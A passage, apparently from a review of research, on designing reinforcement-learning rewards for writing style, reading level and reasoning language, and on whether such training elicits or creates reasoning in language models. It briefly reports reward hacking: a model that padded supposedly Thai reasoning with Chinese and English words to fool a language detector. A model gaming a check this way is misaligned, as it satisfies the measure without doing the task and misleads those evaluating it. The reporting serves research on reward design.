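| Abandons the plot, closer in style | 0.85 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.73 |

The story that abandons the plot gets the highest reward. In a weighted sum, enough style can make up for lost content, unless the content term is large enough to outweigh any possible gain in style. *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* (2026), a paper on synthetic speech, uses a gate instead. If the spoken words differ too much from the script, the whole reward is zero, however expressive the delivery.

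The next table gives the style scores of the trained models and of GPT-oss-120B, the best of the larger models without this training. A score of 1 is the 75th percentile of similarity among pairs of texts by the same author, and 0 is the 25th percentile among pairs by different authors.

| Author | Trained model | GPT-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Austen | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| Twain | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Hardy | 0.82 | 0.51 |
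| Dickens | 0.81 | 0.37 |

These scores come from the same judge that supplied the reward, so they show that training raised the reward, but not that a reader would take the stories for Austen's. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may still respond partly to shared vocabulary, since it began as a model for matching texts by meaning. However, the judge's own training did not include the Austen and Hardy novels. The models did not reproduce some of the more distinctive features, such as the French phrases in *A Tale of Two Cities* and the dialect in *Tess of the d'Urbervilles*.

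### How strong a style should be

Style can also be a matter of degree. Gu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity*, trained a small model to rewrite news summaries for four reading levels, from elementary school to college, and restaurant reviews for five star ratings. The model first imitated rewrites by GPT-4o-mini that had passed an automatic style check. PPO then trained it on this reward:

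reward = 0.5 × sentence score + 0.3 × word score + 0.2 × consistency

For reading level, the sentence score depends on a standard formula, Flesch Reading Ease, in which higher values mean easier text:

Flesch score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

The sentence score is 1 when a rewrite matches the target value and falls along a bell curve on either side. For reviews, the score is the probability that a classifier assigns to the target star rating.

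The word score compares the rewrite's vocabulary with a profile of each level, giving more weight to words that are common at that level and rare elsewhere. "Big" and "hurt" are typical of the elementary profile, while "notably" and "subsequently" are typical of the college one. Small differences in similarity have a large effect on the score. With only two levels, a similarity of 0.30 to the target profile and 0.28 to the other would give a word score of 0.88.

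The consistency term, which is meant to preserve content, matches each word of the rewrite with the word in the original that is closest in meaning and averages the similarities. Because the average covers only words in the rewrite, a model could leave out half the original while barely lowering its score, or not lowering it at all.

The table shows average distances from the target, in Flesch points and in stars. Overlap measures how much of the rewritten summary's wording appears in the same order in the original.

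| Training | Reading level: distance | Overlap | Star rating: distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-4o-mini with instructions) | 15.4 | 59.3% | 0.306 |
| Imitation | 8.8 | 60.5% | 0.223 |
| Imitation, then PPO with all three terms | 5.9 | 58.3% | 0.224 |
| Imitation, then PPO without the sentence score | 5.6 | 57.0% | 0.220 |

Reinforcement learning brought the summaries closer to the intended reading level. The version whose reward did not include the Flesch formula came closest, so the gain does not depend on rewarding the formula directly. However, Gu and colleagues had used Flesch scores to sort the texts behind the vocabulary profiles. For star ratings, reinforcement learning did practically no better than imitation. The paper reports 0.219 for the version with all three terms, but that figure is based on counting a rating of 4.9374 as 0.0374 stars from 5, when it is 0.0626 away.

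It is less clear how well the rewrites preserved the content. Gu and colleagues correctly point out that overlap has to fall when a model changes more words. Overlap therefore can't show whether the meaning changed too. They also did not test the reward without its consistency term. In one of their examples, a review advises customers to order the pitcher of beer, and the college-level version changes this to "imperative to reserve a pitcher of lager".

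Star ratings do not fit the definition of style, because a rewrite that turns "terrible" food into "amazing" food makes a different claim about the food. The better the model scores on the style terms, the less of the original's meaning it can keep.

### Reasoning in the user's language

The choice of language is easier to check. The French company Mistral found that training on mathematics and programming often made its models mix English, Chinese and Russian. For the reasoning model described in *Magistral* (2025), Mistral translated 10% of its English problems into six other languages. A program removes formulas and code, then identifies the language of the problem, the reasoning and the answer. If all three match, it adds a small bonus of 0.1 to the reward.

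Correct formatting earns 0.1, a correct answer another 0.9, and using the right language another 0.1. Ignoring a small length penalty, a correct answer in the wrong language gets 1.0 and a wrong answer in the right language gets 0.2, so the model can't increase its reward by giving up correctness for language. But as with small length penalties, standard GRPO would enlarge the 0.1 difference to full-sized advantages in groups where every response is correct. Mistral avoided this by scaling advantages across many prompts instead of within each group.

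Mistral reports that the model follows the user's language closely and still reasons well. On AIME 2024, it solved 73.6% of the problems in English and between 63.7% and 69.3% in the six other languages. Mistral suggests that the restriction on language may explain this gap, but the original model had a similar one.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai, with and without a language bonus of 0.1 like Mistral's. The first two columns of results are averages over the five languages.

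| Reward | Reasoning steps in the user's language | Accuracy | Accuracy in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 7% | 40.0% | 46.1% |
| With language bonus | 98% | 31.8% | 39.8% |
| With gradually rising language requirement | 98% | 38.3% | 45.0% |

The bonus had the intended effect but lowered accuracy by about eight percentage points. Accuracy also fell on English problems, so the loss can't come only from reasoning in a language the model knows less well. *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) and *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) also found that language rewards lowered accuracy, the second especially in languages with little training data. DeepSeek had seen a slight drop in accuracy with its own language reward.

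The gradual method in the last row avoided most of the loss. The model first imitates English reasoning in which 30% of the lines appear in the other language. During reinforcement learning, a correct response earns the bonus if enough of its steps are in the user's language. The requirement starts at 10% and rises in stages to 95%, each time after 90% of the correct, well-formed responses have met it. Part of the benefit may come from the different imitation data. But when Wang and colleagues kept that data and instead increased the bonus with each additional step in the user's language, the model switched languages sooner and solved fewer problems.

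*Think Natively* (2025) subtracts a full point for using the wrong language, and separately rewards reasoning that agrees with a good English solution. When Wang and colleagues repeated this training, the model hacked the reward by filling its supposedly Thai reasoning with Chinese and English words and including just enough Thai to pass the language detector. Checking each step separately, as the gradual method does, makes such hacking harder.

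The language of a text is part of its style under the definition above, because a good translation keeps the content. But changing the language of a chain of thought changed how many problems the model solved. Like length, language affects the work the model does before it answers.

### Whose taste sets the standard

If an accuracy reward misjudges a claim, someone can show this with better evidence. A length reward leaves little to dispute, because anyone can count the words. A style reward can't be checked against an external fact, so the scorer's taste becomes the standard. Even the Flesch formula, which a program can calculate exactly, is based on a decision to treat long words and sentences as hard to read.

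People's tastes also differ. When Ziegler and colleagues asked two labellers to choose the happiest of four continuations, the labellers agreed 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices. Two of the researchers agreed 62% of the time. A reward model trained on such choices learns a blend of tastes, and a high score from the same labellers shows only that the language model has learned to produce text they like.

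The blend can contain more than its name suggests. The "happiness" reward also included a standard of decency, because the labellers were told to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. This became clear during one training run, when a programming error reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The text stayed fluent, but the model learned to write only sexually explicit continuations, however innocent the opening.

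Readers can also value content more than style. In *StoryLens*, before building their reward, Cui, Mei and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers to rate passages from eight books. Average satisfaction was 3.43 for the originals, 3.51 for versions rewritten only in style, and 4.27 for versions that also added scenes, emotions and other narrative detail. A reward based on readers' satisfaction, like the preference-based writing reward in LongWriter-Zero, can therefore encourage a model to add material when the aim was to change the style.

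Cui and colleagues wanted such additions. Their reward combines a score for how well a rewrite suits a particular reader with a smaller term that keeps the rewrite between 0.7 and 1.3 times the original's length. The reward doesn't measure faithfulness to the original story, which they check separately after training. One of their two measures of faithfulness accepts any invented detail that doesn't contradict the story.

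## What it means to elicit reasoning

*DeepSeek-R1* popularized a recipe that rewards the final answer and does not score the reasoning text. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way and also skipped the usual stage of imitating good answers, because the company suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model tried.

Over 10,400 training steps, the model increasingly checked its work, reconsidered earlier steps and tried other approaches. DeepSeek counted how often it used ten words that three experts had chosen as signs of this, including "wait", "verify" and "mistake", and found that the count rose to five to seven times its starting level. The word "wait" hardly appeared early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. In one response, the model was partway through solving an equation with nested square roots when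 it wrote "That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the original equation.

These counts are a rough measure. The list also includes "but" and "however", which have many other uses, and longer responses contain more of every word. DeepSeek also doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, close to when "wait" spiked, which may explain part of the jump. The gain in accuracy is clearer, rising from about 55% to 90% on the hardest level of the MATH problems.

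### Three claims in one word

Researchers who say that this training elicits reasoning may be making any of three claims, and different evidence would refute each. Here, "base model" means the model before reinforcement learning.

| Claim | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|
| The base model can already check its work and backtrack | No prompt, opening words or amount of sampling gets it to do so |
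| Training makes this behaviour frequent, which improves the answers | The behaviour is no more common after training, or the improvement comes from something else |
| Training makes no new problems solvable | The trained model reliably solves problems that the base model fails in a very large number of attempts |

A model could already know how to check a calculation but be unable to finish a long proof until training made each step more reliable. Evidence that a behaviour existed before training therefore doesn't show that training adds no new solutions. That claim is also the hardest to test, because a model has some chance of producing almost any text, so researchers have to choose how many failed attempts make a problem count as unsolvable.

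### Many attempts by the base model

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this kind of training using pass@k, the share of problems solved in at least one of k attempts. The mathematics tests covered Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts at each problem, the largest base model solved about nine percentage points more of the Minerva problems than its trained counterpart. Tests of programming and of mathematics with images showed the same pattern.

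With so many attempts, a model may reach the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, the school mathematics set, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The samples are small, but they give no sign that guessing favoured the base model. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, since a program must pass every test.

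After training, more problems had success rates near 100%, but more also had a success rate of zero. In a separate experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. Sampling 32 responses per prompt instead of 8 helped slightly, as did making the trained model's output more random, but neither closed the gap with the untrained model. A small KL penalty made pass@128 much lower.

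A fall in pass@256 shows that training lost more solutions than it gained, but it may still have gained some. Yue and colleagues therefore compared which problems each model solved, and on AIME 2024 the trained model solved almost none that the base model had not. They also used perplexity, which is based on the average log probability of a token, to measure how predictable the trained model's responses were to the base model. These responses were about as predictable as the base model's own most typical ones. They conclude that the base model could already produce all of this reasoning.

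The comparison of solved problems is better evidence than the perplexity test, which covered only two problems. Perplexity is also an average, so it can hide a few decisive choices. Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens, each with a 95% probability under the base model. Its perplexity is 1.05. If ten of those tokens had a probability of 1% instead, the perplexity would rise only to 1.10, although the chance of making all ten choices would be one in 10^20.

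Pass@k can also detect when training expands the set of problems a model can solve. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's responses, solved more problems than its base model across the whole range of k. Yue and colleagues conclude that imitating a stronger model can add new ways of reasoning, but that the reinforcement learning they tested did not.

### Two words at the start of an answer

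If the base model can already reason, a small change to its output might be enough to make it do so. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first two tokens of each response and let the model write the rest, without changing its parameters. They collected 20 openings that the model was already likely to use and chose the one that produced the most agreement among its sampled answers, without needing to know the correct answers.

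For Olmo-3-7B, the chosen opening was a full stop and a blank line, followed by "Okay". It raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% of a version trained with reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%, about the same as its trained counterpart. Both openings also made responses longer, but other openings produced even longer responses that were less accurate than those with no fixed opening.

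Reinforcement learning raised the probability of the Olmo opening from 0.14 to 0.65 and that of the Qwen opening from 0.04 to 0.58. The base and trained models' predictions differed most in the first two tokens and were similar afterwards when both models were given the same preceding text. The base Olmo model matched the trained model's accuracy when it continued openings that the trained model had written.

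The training data explains why "Okay" has this effect. The last part of Olmo's pretraining included synthetic examples of reasoning, 83% of which began with "Okay". Wang, Dravid and colleagues repeated a shortened version of this stage with "okay" replaced by "chicken". Starting a response with "Chicken" then gave 37.2% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% without the replacement. In a further version, they also put "Okay" before short questions. Starting a response with "Okay" then led the model to write a new question instead of solving the one it had, and accuracy fell to 0.2%.

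This is strong evidence that some base models can already reason and that training makes them do so more often. This ability may come from examples of reasoning in their pretraining data. The researchers found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, and they suggest that differences in such data could be the reason. The experiments mainly measure accuracy on a single attempt, so they are weaker evidence about whether training lets models solve problems they could not solve before.

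### Formatting and reasoning inside a small model

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for changes inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret, such as one that responds to paragraph breaks. Separately trained autoencoders number their features arbitrarily, so they trained a single SAE on activity from the base model and every saved stage of training. This let them follow the same features over 600 training steps.

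In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the changes were small and mostly in the late layers. Features for arithmetic signs, mathematical formatting and breaks between steps became stronger, while some features for the objects and units in a problem became weaker. The researchers then artificially strengthened the features for signs, formatting and breaks in the base model, a technique called steering.

| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | Required format used |
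|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Base with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Du and colleagues report that steering recovers about 80% of the gain from training, although in these results the steered model does slightly better than the trained one. Either way, most of the gain came from putting answers in the required format. When answers in any format are counted, accuracy rose by only 3.3 points, which could be due to chance, so the steering experiment provides little evidence about reasoning.

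A test on another small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, examines more directly whether training produces new solutions. Du and colleagues found 29 GSM8K problems that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards when it picked the most likely token at each step. They then sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, and it solved all 29 at least once. These problems were fairly easy for the base model, however. It succeeded on an average of 23.5% of attempts, and it solved a problem within four attempts 60% of the time.

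The same study gives evidence that training can do more than change the format. Du and colleagues found that the early plateau came from the scheduled decay of the learning rate, not from a limit of the model. When they resumed training for 2,000 steps at a constant rate, accuracy reached 40.8%, counting correct answers in any format, compared with 30.0% for the base model. This shows better reasoning on a single attempt, but without a pass@k test of the base model, it doesn't show whether that model could already solve the extra problems given more attempts.

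The trained model also needs a particular group of features for arithmetic. Suppressing them lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2%. The base model has these features too, but their activity faded over the course of a response, whereas in the trained model it persisted. Holding their activity at a fixed level in the base model recovered only 6 points of a 34-point gain. The base model already had the components of the skill, but training changed how the model used them over a whole response.

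### Which decisions produce the gain

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the gain from reinforcement learning came from particular tokens. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on mathematics problems, after removing any that duplicated AIME 2022 or 2023, and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Training raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32%. The trained model nearly always opened with "Alright, I have this problem" and used "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model.

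At each position, the main experiment compared the two models' most likely next tokens given the text so far. Where they matched, the program sampled the next token from the base model. Where they differed, it used the trained model's most likely token. The models differed at about 4% of positions, yet using the trained model's tokens there recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1 (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%). Each of those tokens affects everything the base model writes after it. The combined responses averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504 and nearly twice the base model's 3,248.

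Further experiments separated the opening from the later choices:

| Change to the base model's output | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.00% | 30.00% |
| "Alright" at the start | 13.23% | 35.00% |
| "Alright", then the base model's top token wherever the two differ | 14.74% | 36.67% |
| The trained model's token wherever the two differ | 18.44% | 43.33% |
| "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.48% | 20.83% |
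| Trained model, for comparison | 19.32% | 40.00% |

The opening recovered 35% of the gain. The trained model's later choices added another 5.2 points, or 56% of the gain. Using the base model's top token at the same places added only 1.5 points, so most of that benefit came from which tokens the trained model chose rather than from less randomness.

The rule for "Wait" shows that a common sign of good reasoning does not necessarily cause it. The rule inserted the word when the base model started a new section after a formula, whether or not anything needed checking, and accuracy fell by more than half. In successful combined responses to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2.6% were opening and pause words or the prefix "Re". The more frequent checking that DeepSeek observed may therefore help only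 at the right moment.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether training only makes the base model's likely responses more likely. They tested this with power sampling, which raises the probability of each response to the fourth power, and found no consistent gain on AIME. This doesn't rule out other kinds of reweighting, because power sampling favours likely responses whether or not they are correct, whereas the reward favours correct ones.

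The next table, based on a separate and larger set of samples, shows the share of the 120 problems solved as the number of attempts increased.

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model | Base model with borrowed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.26% | 19.77% | 18.98% |
| 16 | 31.02% | 39.41% | 41.69% |
| 64 | 43.29% | 51.85% | 54.73% |
| 256 | 61.64% | 61.40% | 67.50% |

The trained model's lead over the base model disappeared at 256 attempts, much as Yue and colleagues had found. The combination beat the trained model by about six points, which is statistically significant, and beat the base model by about as much, which is not quite significant. Using the trained model for 92% of whole responses and the base model for the rest gave only 61.45%, so the advantage comes from combining the two within a response. The combination runs both models at every step, so each attempt takes more compute.

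The experiment locates the gain in a small share of tokens, but it doesn't settle whether the gain is new. The successful combined responses to problems that the base model had failed contained about 240 replacements each. A token that isn't the base model's first choice can have a probability of at most 50%, so the chance that the base model would make all 240 choices on its own is below one in 10^72. That doesn't show the gain is new, because any particular long text is extremely improbable, most of the replacements were rewordings, and many other texts lead to the same answer. Only sampling the base model shows how often it reaches the answer by any route, and with 256 attempts it did so for as many problems as the trained model.

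Zhang and colleagues likewise say that their findings do not establish that training creates reasoning unavailable to the base model. The findings do show that the trained model's low coverage at 256 attempts understates the value of its choices, since the same choices solve more problems when the base model supplies the variety.

### Training on steps, testing on chains

A different experiment separates practice on single steps from the ability to combine them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, invented four systems of symbols with their own arithmetic, so that the problems could not have appeared in pretraining. In one, the letters A to Z stand for the numbers 0 to 25, and the model adds two groups of three letters position by position, starting again at A after Z. The sum of "A, C, Z" and "B, B, C" is "B, D, B".

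In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with GRPO for 100 steps on problems with one operation, then tested them on problems with two to five. Before training, the models failed some of these problems in all 128 attempts. After training, 22.6% of those problems had a success rate of at least 12.5%, and the average success rate among that 22.6% was about 60%. The training data contained only one-operation problems, so the models can't have memorised how to solve longer ones.

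The explanation is mostly that the accuracies of individual steps multiply. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time and the steps are independent, it gets five in a row right 0.24% of the time (0.3^5). If training raises the rate per step to 70%, it gets all five right 16.8% of the time, about 70 times as often. Measured accuracy on whole problems followed the product of the step accuracies fairly closely, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

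This also explains how a model can learn to solve problems that are at first too hard to train on directly. With GRPO and groups of eight, only about 2% of groups would contain both right and wrong answers to the five-step problem, compared with 94% for a single step with a 30% success rate. Practice on the steps makes the longer problem solvable, and training could then continue on that problem.

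Wang, Li and colleagues regard this as a new capability, but their definition depends on the number of attempts. If a model fails all 128 attempts, its true success rate is below about 2.3% with 95% confidence, but not necessarily zero. In the five-step example, the base model would have a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024. The Llama and Gemma models also became noticeably worse at some single steps they had already mastered, which fits the loss of coverage that Yue and colleagues observed.

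### A curriculum with help from a teacher

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to raise pass@256. In each of three rounds, they sampled the model 256 times per problem to find the ones it rarely or never solved. A teacher model wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 of these, and the model learned to imitate them. They then trained the model with GRPO on problems chosen to suit its new level. The table shows the average change in pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, in percentage points.

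| Starting model | Ordinary GRPO | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +1.2 | +8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −5.0 | +10.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +14.1 | +17.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −15.0 | +7.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | +2.0 | +5.8 |
| Average | −0.5 | +9.8 |

Across the five models, the starting model failed all 256 attempts at a problem in 538 cases. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these, but failed 38 problems they had previously solved. Some of the 226 may be due to luck. A problem with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 28% chance of no success in 256 attempts, and a 72% chance of at least one in the next 256, even without training. But luck can't explain the rise in average pass@256, because it is as likely to lower the average as to raise it.

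The teacher's solutions may have supplied the missing ideas, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone can extend the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues had already found that imitating a stronger model raises coverage. Cai and colleagues compare the curriculum only with the starting model and with ordinary GRPO, so their results can't separate the effect of imitation from that of the reinforcement learning that followed.

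The ordinary GRPO run on Qwen3-8B raised pass@256 by 14.1 points without a teacher, which seems to be the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning alone can make new problems solvable. However, the starting model solved only 20.3% of MATH-500 on one attempt, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 76.0% for Qwen3-8B-Base. The test setup, such as the prompt or the limit on response length, may have lowered the starting model's score, and training may have corrected that instead of adding new solutions.

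### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how many responses people sample for each problem. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 0.24% to 16.8%, this looks like a new ability to someone who samples ten responses, but like an existing ability made more reliable to someone who samples a thousand. Both descriptions are accurate. For any fixed number of attempts, training can make new problems solvable, as the experiment with single steps shows. But if "unsolvable" means that the base model could never produce a solution, no number of failed attempts can prove that a problem is unsolvable.

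The length of training matters too, but longer training seems to help only while the model can still learn from the problems. In the small model that Du and colleagues studied, about 86% of the total change in the strengthened features occurred within 50 steps. Most of that early change was in formatting, and reasoning improved more slowly, so a short run can miss later gains. They also cite *ProRL* (2025), which reports that prolonged training can extend what a model solves. Yet Yue and colleagues saw pass@256 fall as training continued, and the models trained on single steps needed only 100 training steps to solve longer problems.

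Whether training produces new solutions depends on how hard the problems are. When the base model already succeeds in a quarter of its attempts, as on the 29 GSM8K problems, training does little beyond making it more reliable. When the model almost never succeeds, ordinary GRPO has nothing to reinforce. New solutions are most likely on problems between these two levels of difficulty, or where the model can practise the parts of a hard problem separately.

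Problem difficulty also affects how much one can achieve without training. In another test by Du and colleagues, a few worked examples in the prompt raised a base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost matching the 76.0% it reached after reinforcement learning. On the harder MATH-500, the examples raised it only from 36.0% to 45.2%, compared with 61.4% after training. Similarly, in the two studies of opening words, the opening recovered almost the whole gain on MATH-500 in one and about a third on AIME in the other. Difficulty can't be the only reason, because the opening also brought Qwen3-14B up to its trained counterpart's level on AIME 2024. The two studies also used different models, training problems and limits on response length.

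## How controlling facts and length differs from eliciting reasoning

The rewards described so far suggest a distinction between two kinds of training. Controlling rewards a property of the text itself, such as its length or factual precision, while eliciting rewards a correct result and leaves the route open. If the distinction is sound, the two should differ on four criteria:

| Criterion | Controlling | Eliciting |
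|---|---|---|
| What the reward inspects | A property of the text, such as its length or the accuracy of its claims | Whether the result is correct |
| Whether the reward covers the reasoning text | Often | No |
| Whether the model already had the ability | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Whether gains carry over to other tasks | Rarely | Often |

The first two criteria depend only on the reward formula. The other two depend on what training does to the model, which can be determined only by experiment. The distinction is most useful if a reward's design predicts its effects.

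### Clear and mixed cases

Some rewards fit the table well. A reward for the word count of a summary depends only on the text, and nobody would expect it to improve a model's mathematics. A right-or-wrong reward in mathematics does not score the reasoning, and the pass@k evidence suggests that the base model could already solve most of the problems that the trained model solves.

Other rewards have features of both kinds. L1 rewards a correct answer and penalizes the length of the chain of thought. The long-answer reward from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues scores claims but not the reasoning. For short factual questions, the first criterion doesn't separate the two kinds, because the result is also the only claim in the text, as when a model answers "Canberra" to "What is the capital of Australia?"

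In one sense, all training with a KL penalty is elicitation, because it only reweights responses that the model could already give. The third criterion is therefore informative only when applied to a realistic number of attempts. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that answer-checking rewards change the distribution of final outputs, not the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors. This fits elicitation, but training for brevity might also leave those representations unchanged.

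### Recalling facts without reasoning

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train three instruction-tuned models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, to answer single-fact questions without a chain of thought. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared each answer with a reference answer, and the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. To rule out memorisation, the researchers removed every test question that asked for the same fact as a training question.

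| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% → 69.9% | 30.2% → 46.4% | 23.5% → 31.4% | 5.4% → 4.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 54.9% → 65.9% | 22.8% → 36.9% | 21.1% → 27.5% | 3.6% → 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.4% → 59.9% | 21.4% → 34.1% | 17.0% → 22.3% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

The relative gain averaged about 27% across all twelve results, including those on SimpleQA, where accuracy hardly changed. On the other three sets, it averaged 36%.

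Yang and colleagues attribute the failure on SimpleQA to sparse rewards, since the models seldom produced a correct answer to reinforce. Stricter grading caused a similar problem. When the reward required the exact wording of the reference, the Llama model reached only 32.1% on Natural Questions instead of 46.4%.

Other methods improved accuracy less than reinforcement learning did. On Natural Questions, the Llama model scored 29.5% after imitating reference answers, 30.5% after DPO, and 36.7% after repeatedly imitating its own correct answers. Taking the most common of 32 answers from the untrained model helped only slightly.

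Sampling provides evidence that the models already knew these facts. The trained models often did as well with one or two attempts as the untrained ones did with 16 or 32, and the gap was much smaller at 256 attempts. Training was also more likely to correct a wrong answer if the untrained model sometimes gave the right one. Among test questions that the untrained model got wrong with its most likely answer, training fixed about 52% of those for which 9 to 16 of 128 samples were correct, but only 6% to 13% of those for which no sample was correct.

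The most useful training questions were the ones the model had failed in all 128 attempts. They made up about 18% of the data, and training on them alone gave 83% of the gain from the full set. The same number of questions that the model had answered correctly in 3 to 64 attempts gave 70%, and the same number of easier ones gave 31%. The three gains come from separate training runs, so they need not add up to 100%.

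As in mathematics, a model that fails a question 128 times may still be able to answer it. If it has a 0.5% chance of answering each of 1,000 such questions correctly, eight responses per question will include about 40 correct ones in total, and GRPO strongly reinforces such rare successes.

This training elicits an ability by the third criterion, although it rewards factual accuracy. It also meets the fourth criterion, because models trained on one set of questions improved on the others, again except SimpleQA. The second criterion does not apply, since there was no reasoning text to score.

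The effect may be smaller than it appears, for two reasons. First, the accuracy figures count a refusal as a failure, and a right-or-wrong reward discourages refusals, so some of the gain may come from guesses on questions that the models used to decline. Second, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller gain in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*. They trained Qwen3-8B to answer without reasoning, and its average over six question sets rose only from 25.7% to 26.7%. They had selected training questions on which answering with and without reasoning gave clearly different results, which may partly explain the smaller gain.

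Reasoning can also help recall. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, let GPT-OSS-20B reason before answering TriviaQA questions and rewarded only the answer and its format. Accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA, from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions and from 25.5% to 27.6% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts. Answers could differ in wording from the reference and still count as correct. By exact match, the TriviaQA gain was 27.1 points instead of 9.9. Much of the exact-match gain therefore reflects learning to give the answer in the expected form.

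The same study suggests that training on mathematics does not elicit the full benefit of reasoning for recall. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised recall in four reasoning models by an average of 0.8 points, but lowered mathematics scores in three of them. After training on trivia, the reasoning grew only from 94 to 107 tokens and did not look consistently better, but the model often reached the right answer sooner. Eliciting reasoning can therefore improve recall without visibly improving the reasoning text.

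### Better mathematics from chat prompts

Yin and colleagues varied the prompts and the reward separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on sets of 5,000 prompts, drawn from mathematics problems, questions in many academic subjects, or ordinary chat requests. They scored the responses with either an answer check or a reward model, but only the reward model could score responses to chat requests.

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
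|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answer check | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects, answer check | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

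All five kinds of training improved mathematics and programming by similar amounts. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics, yet chat training nearly matched training with the answer check on MATH500 and trailed it by 2.6 points on AIME. Conversational quality, shown in the last two columns, depended much more on the kind of training and improved most with a reward model and prompts that allow many kinds of answer.

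Training with answer checks initially improved conversation, raising the AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to about 30. Part of this gain may come from the model learning to finish its responses. The base model hit the length limit on 25.6% of Arena-Hard prompts, compared with 3.2% after mathematics training. Training on more prompts with answer checks added little. General-Reasoner-4B, trained on 46 times as many such prompts, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval and 65.0 on Arena-Hard.

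The gains in mathematics came at least partly from fewer reasoning errors, which fell on MATH500 from 26.6% of responses to 19.6% with the answer check and 20.0% with chat training. Formatting errors were rare throughout. On three years of AIME problems, the share solved within 32 attempts rose from 33.3% to 38.9% with the answer check and 36.7% with chat training. On the 2026 problems alone, however, the base model solved 36.7%, compared with 30.0% after training with the answer check and 26.7% after chat training. Each year has only 30 problems, so neither pattern is firm evidence about new solutions.

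These results are hard to reconcile with the proposed distinction. Chat training is controlling by the first two criteria, because the reward model scored the whole response, including any reasoning in it, but it looks like eliciting by the fourth, because it improved performance in mathematics and programming, which the prompts barely covered.

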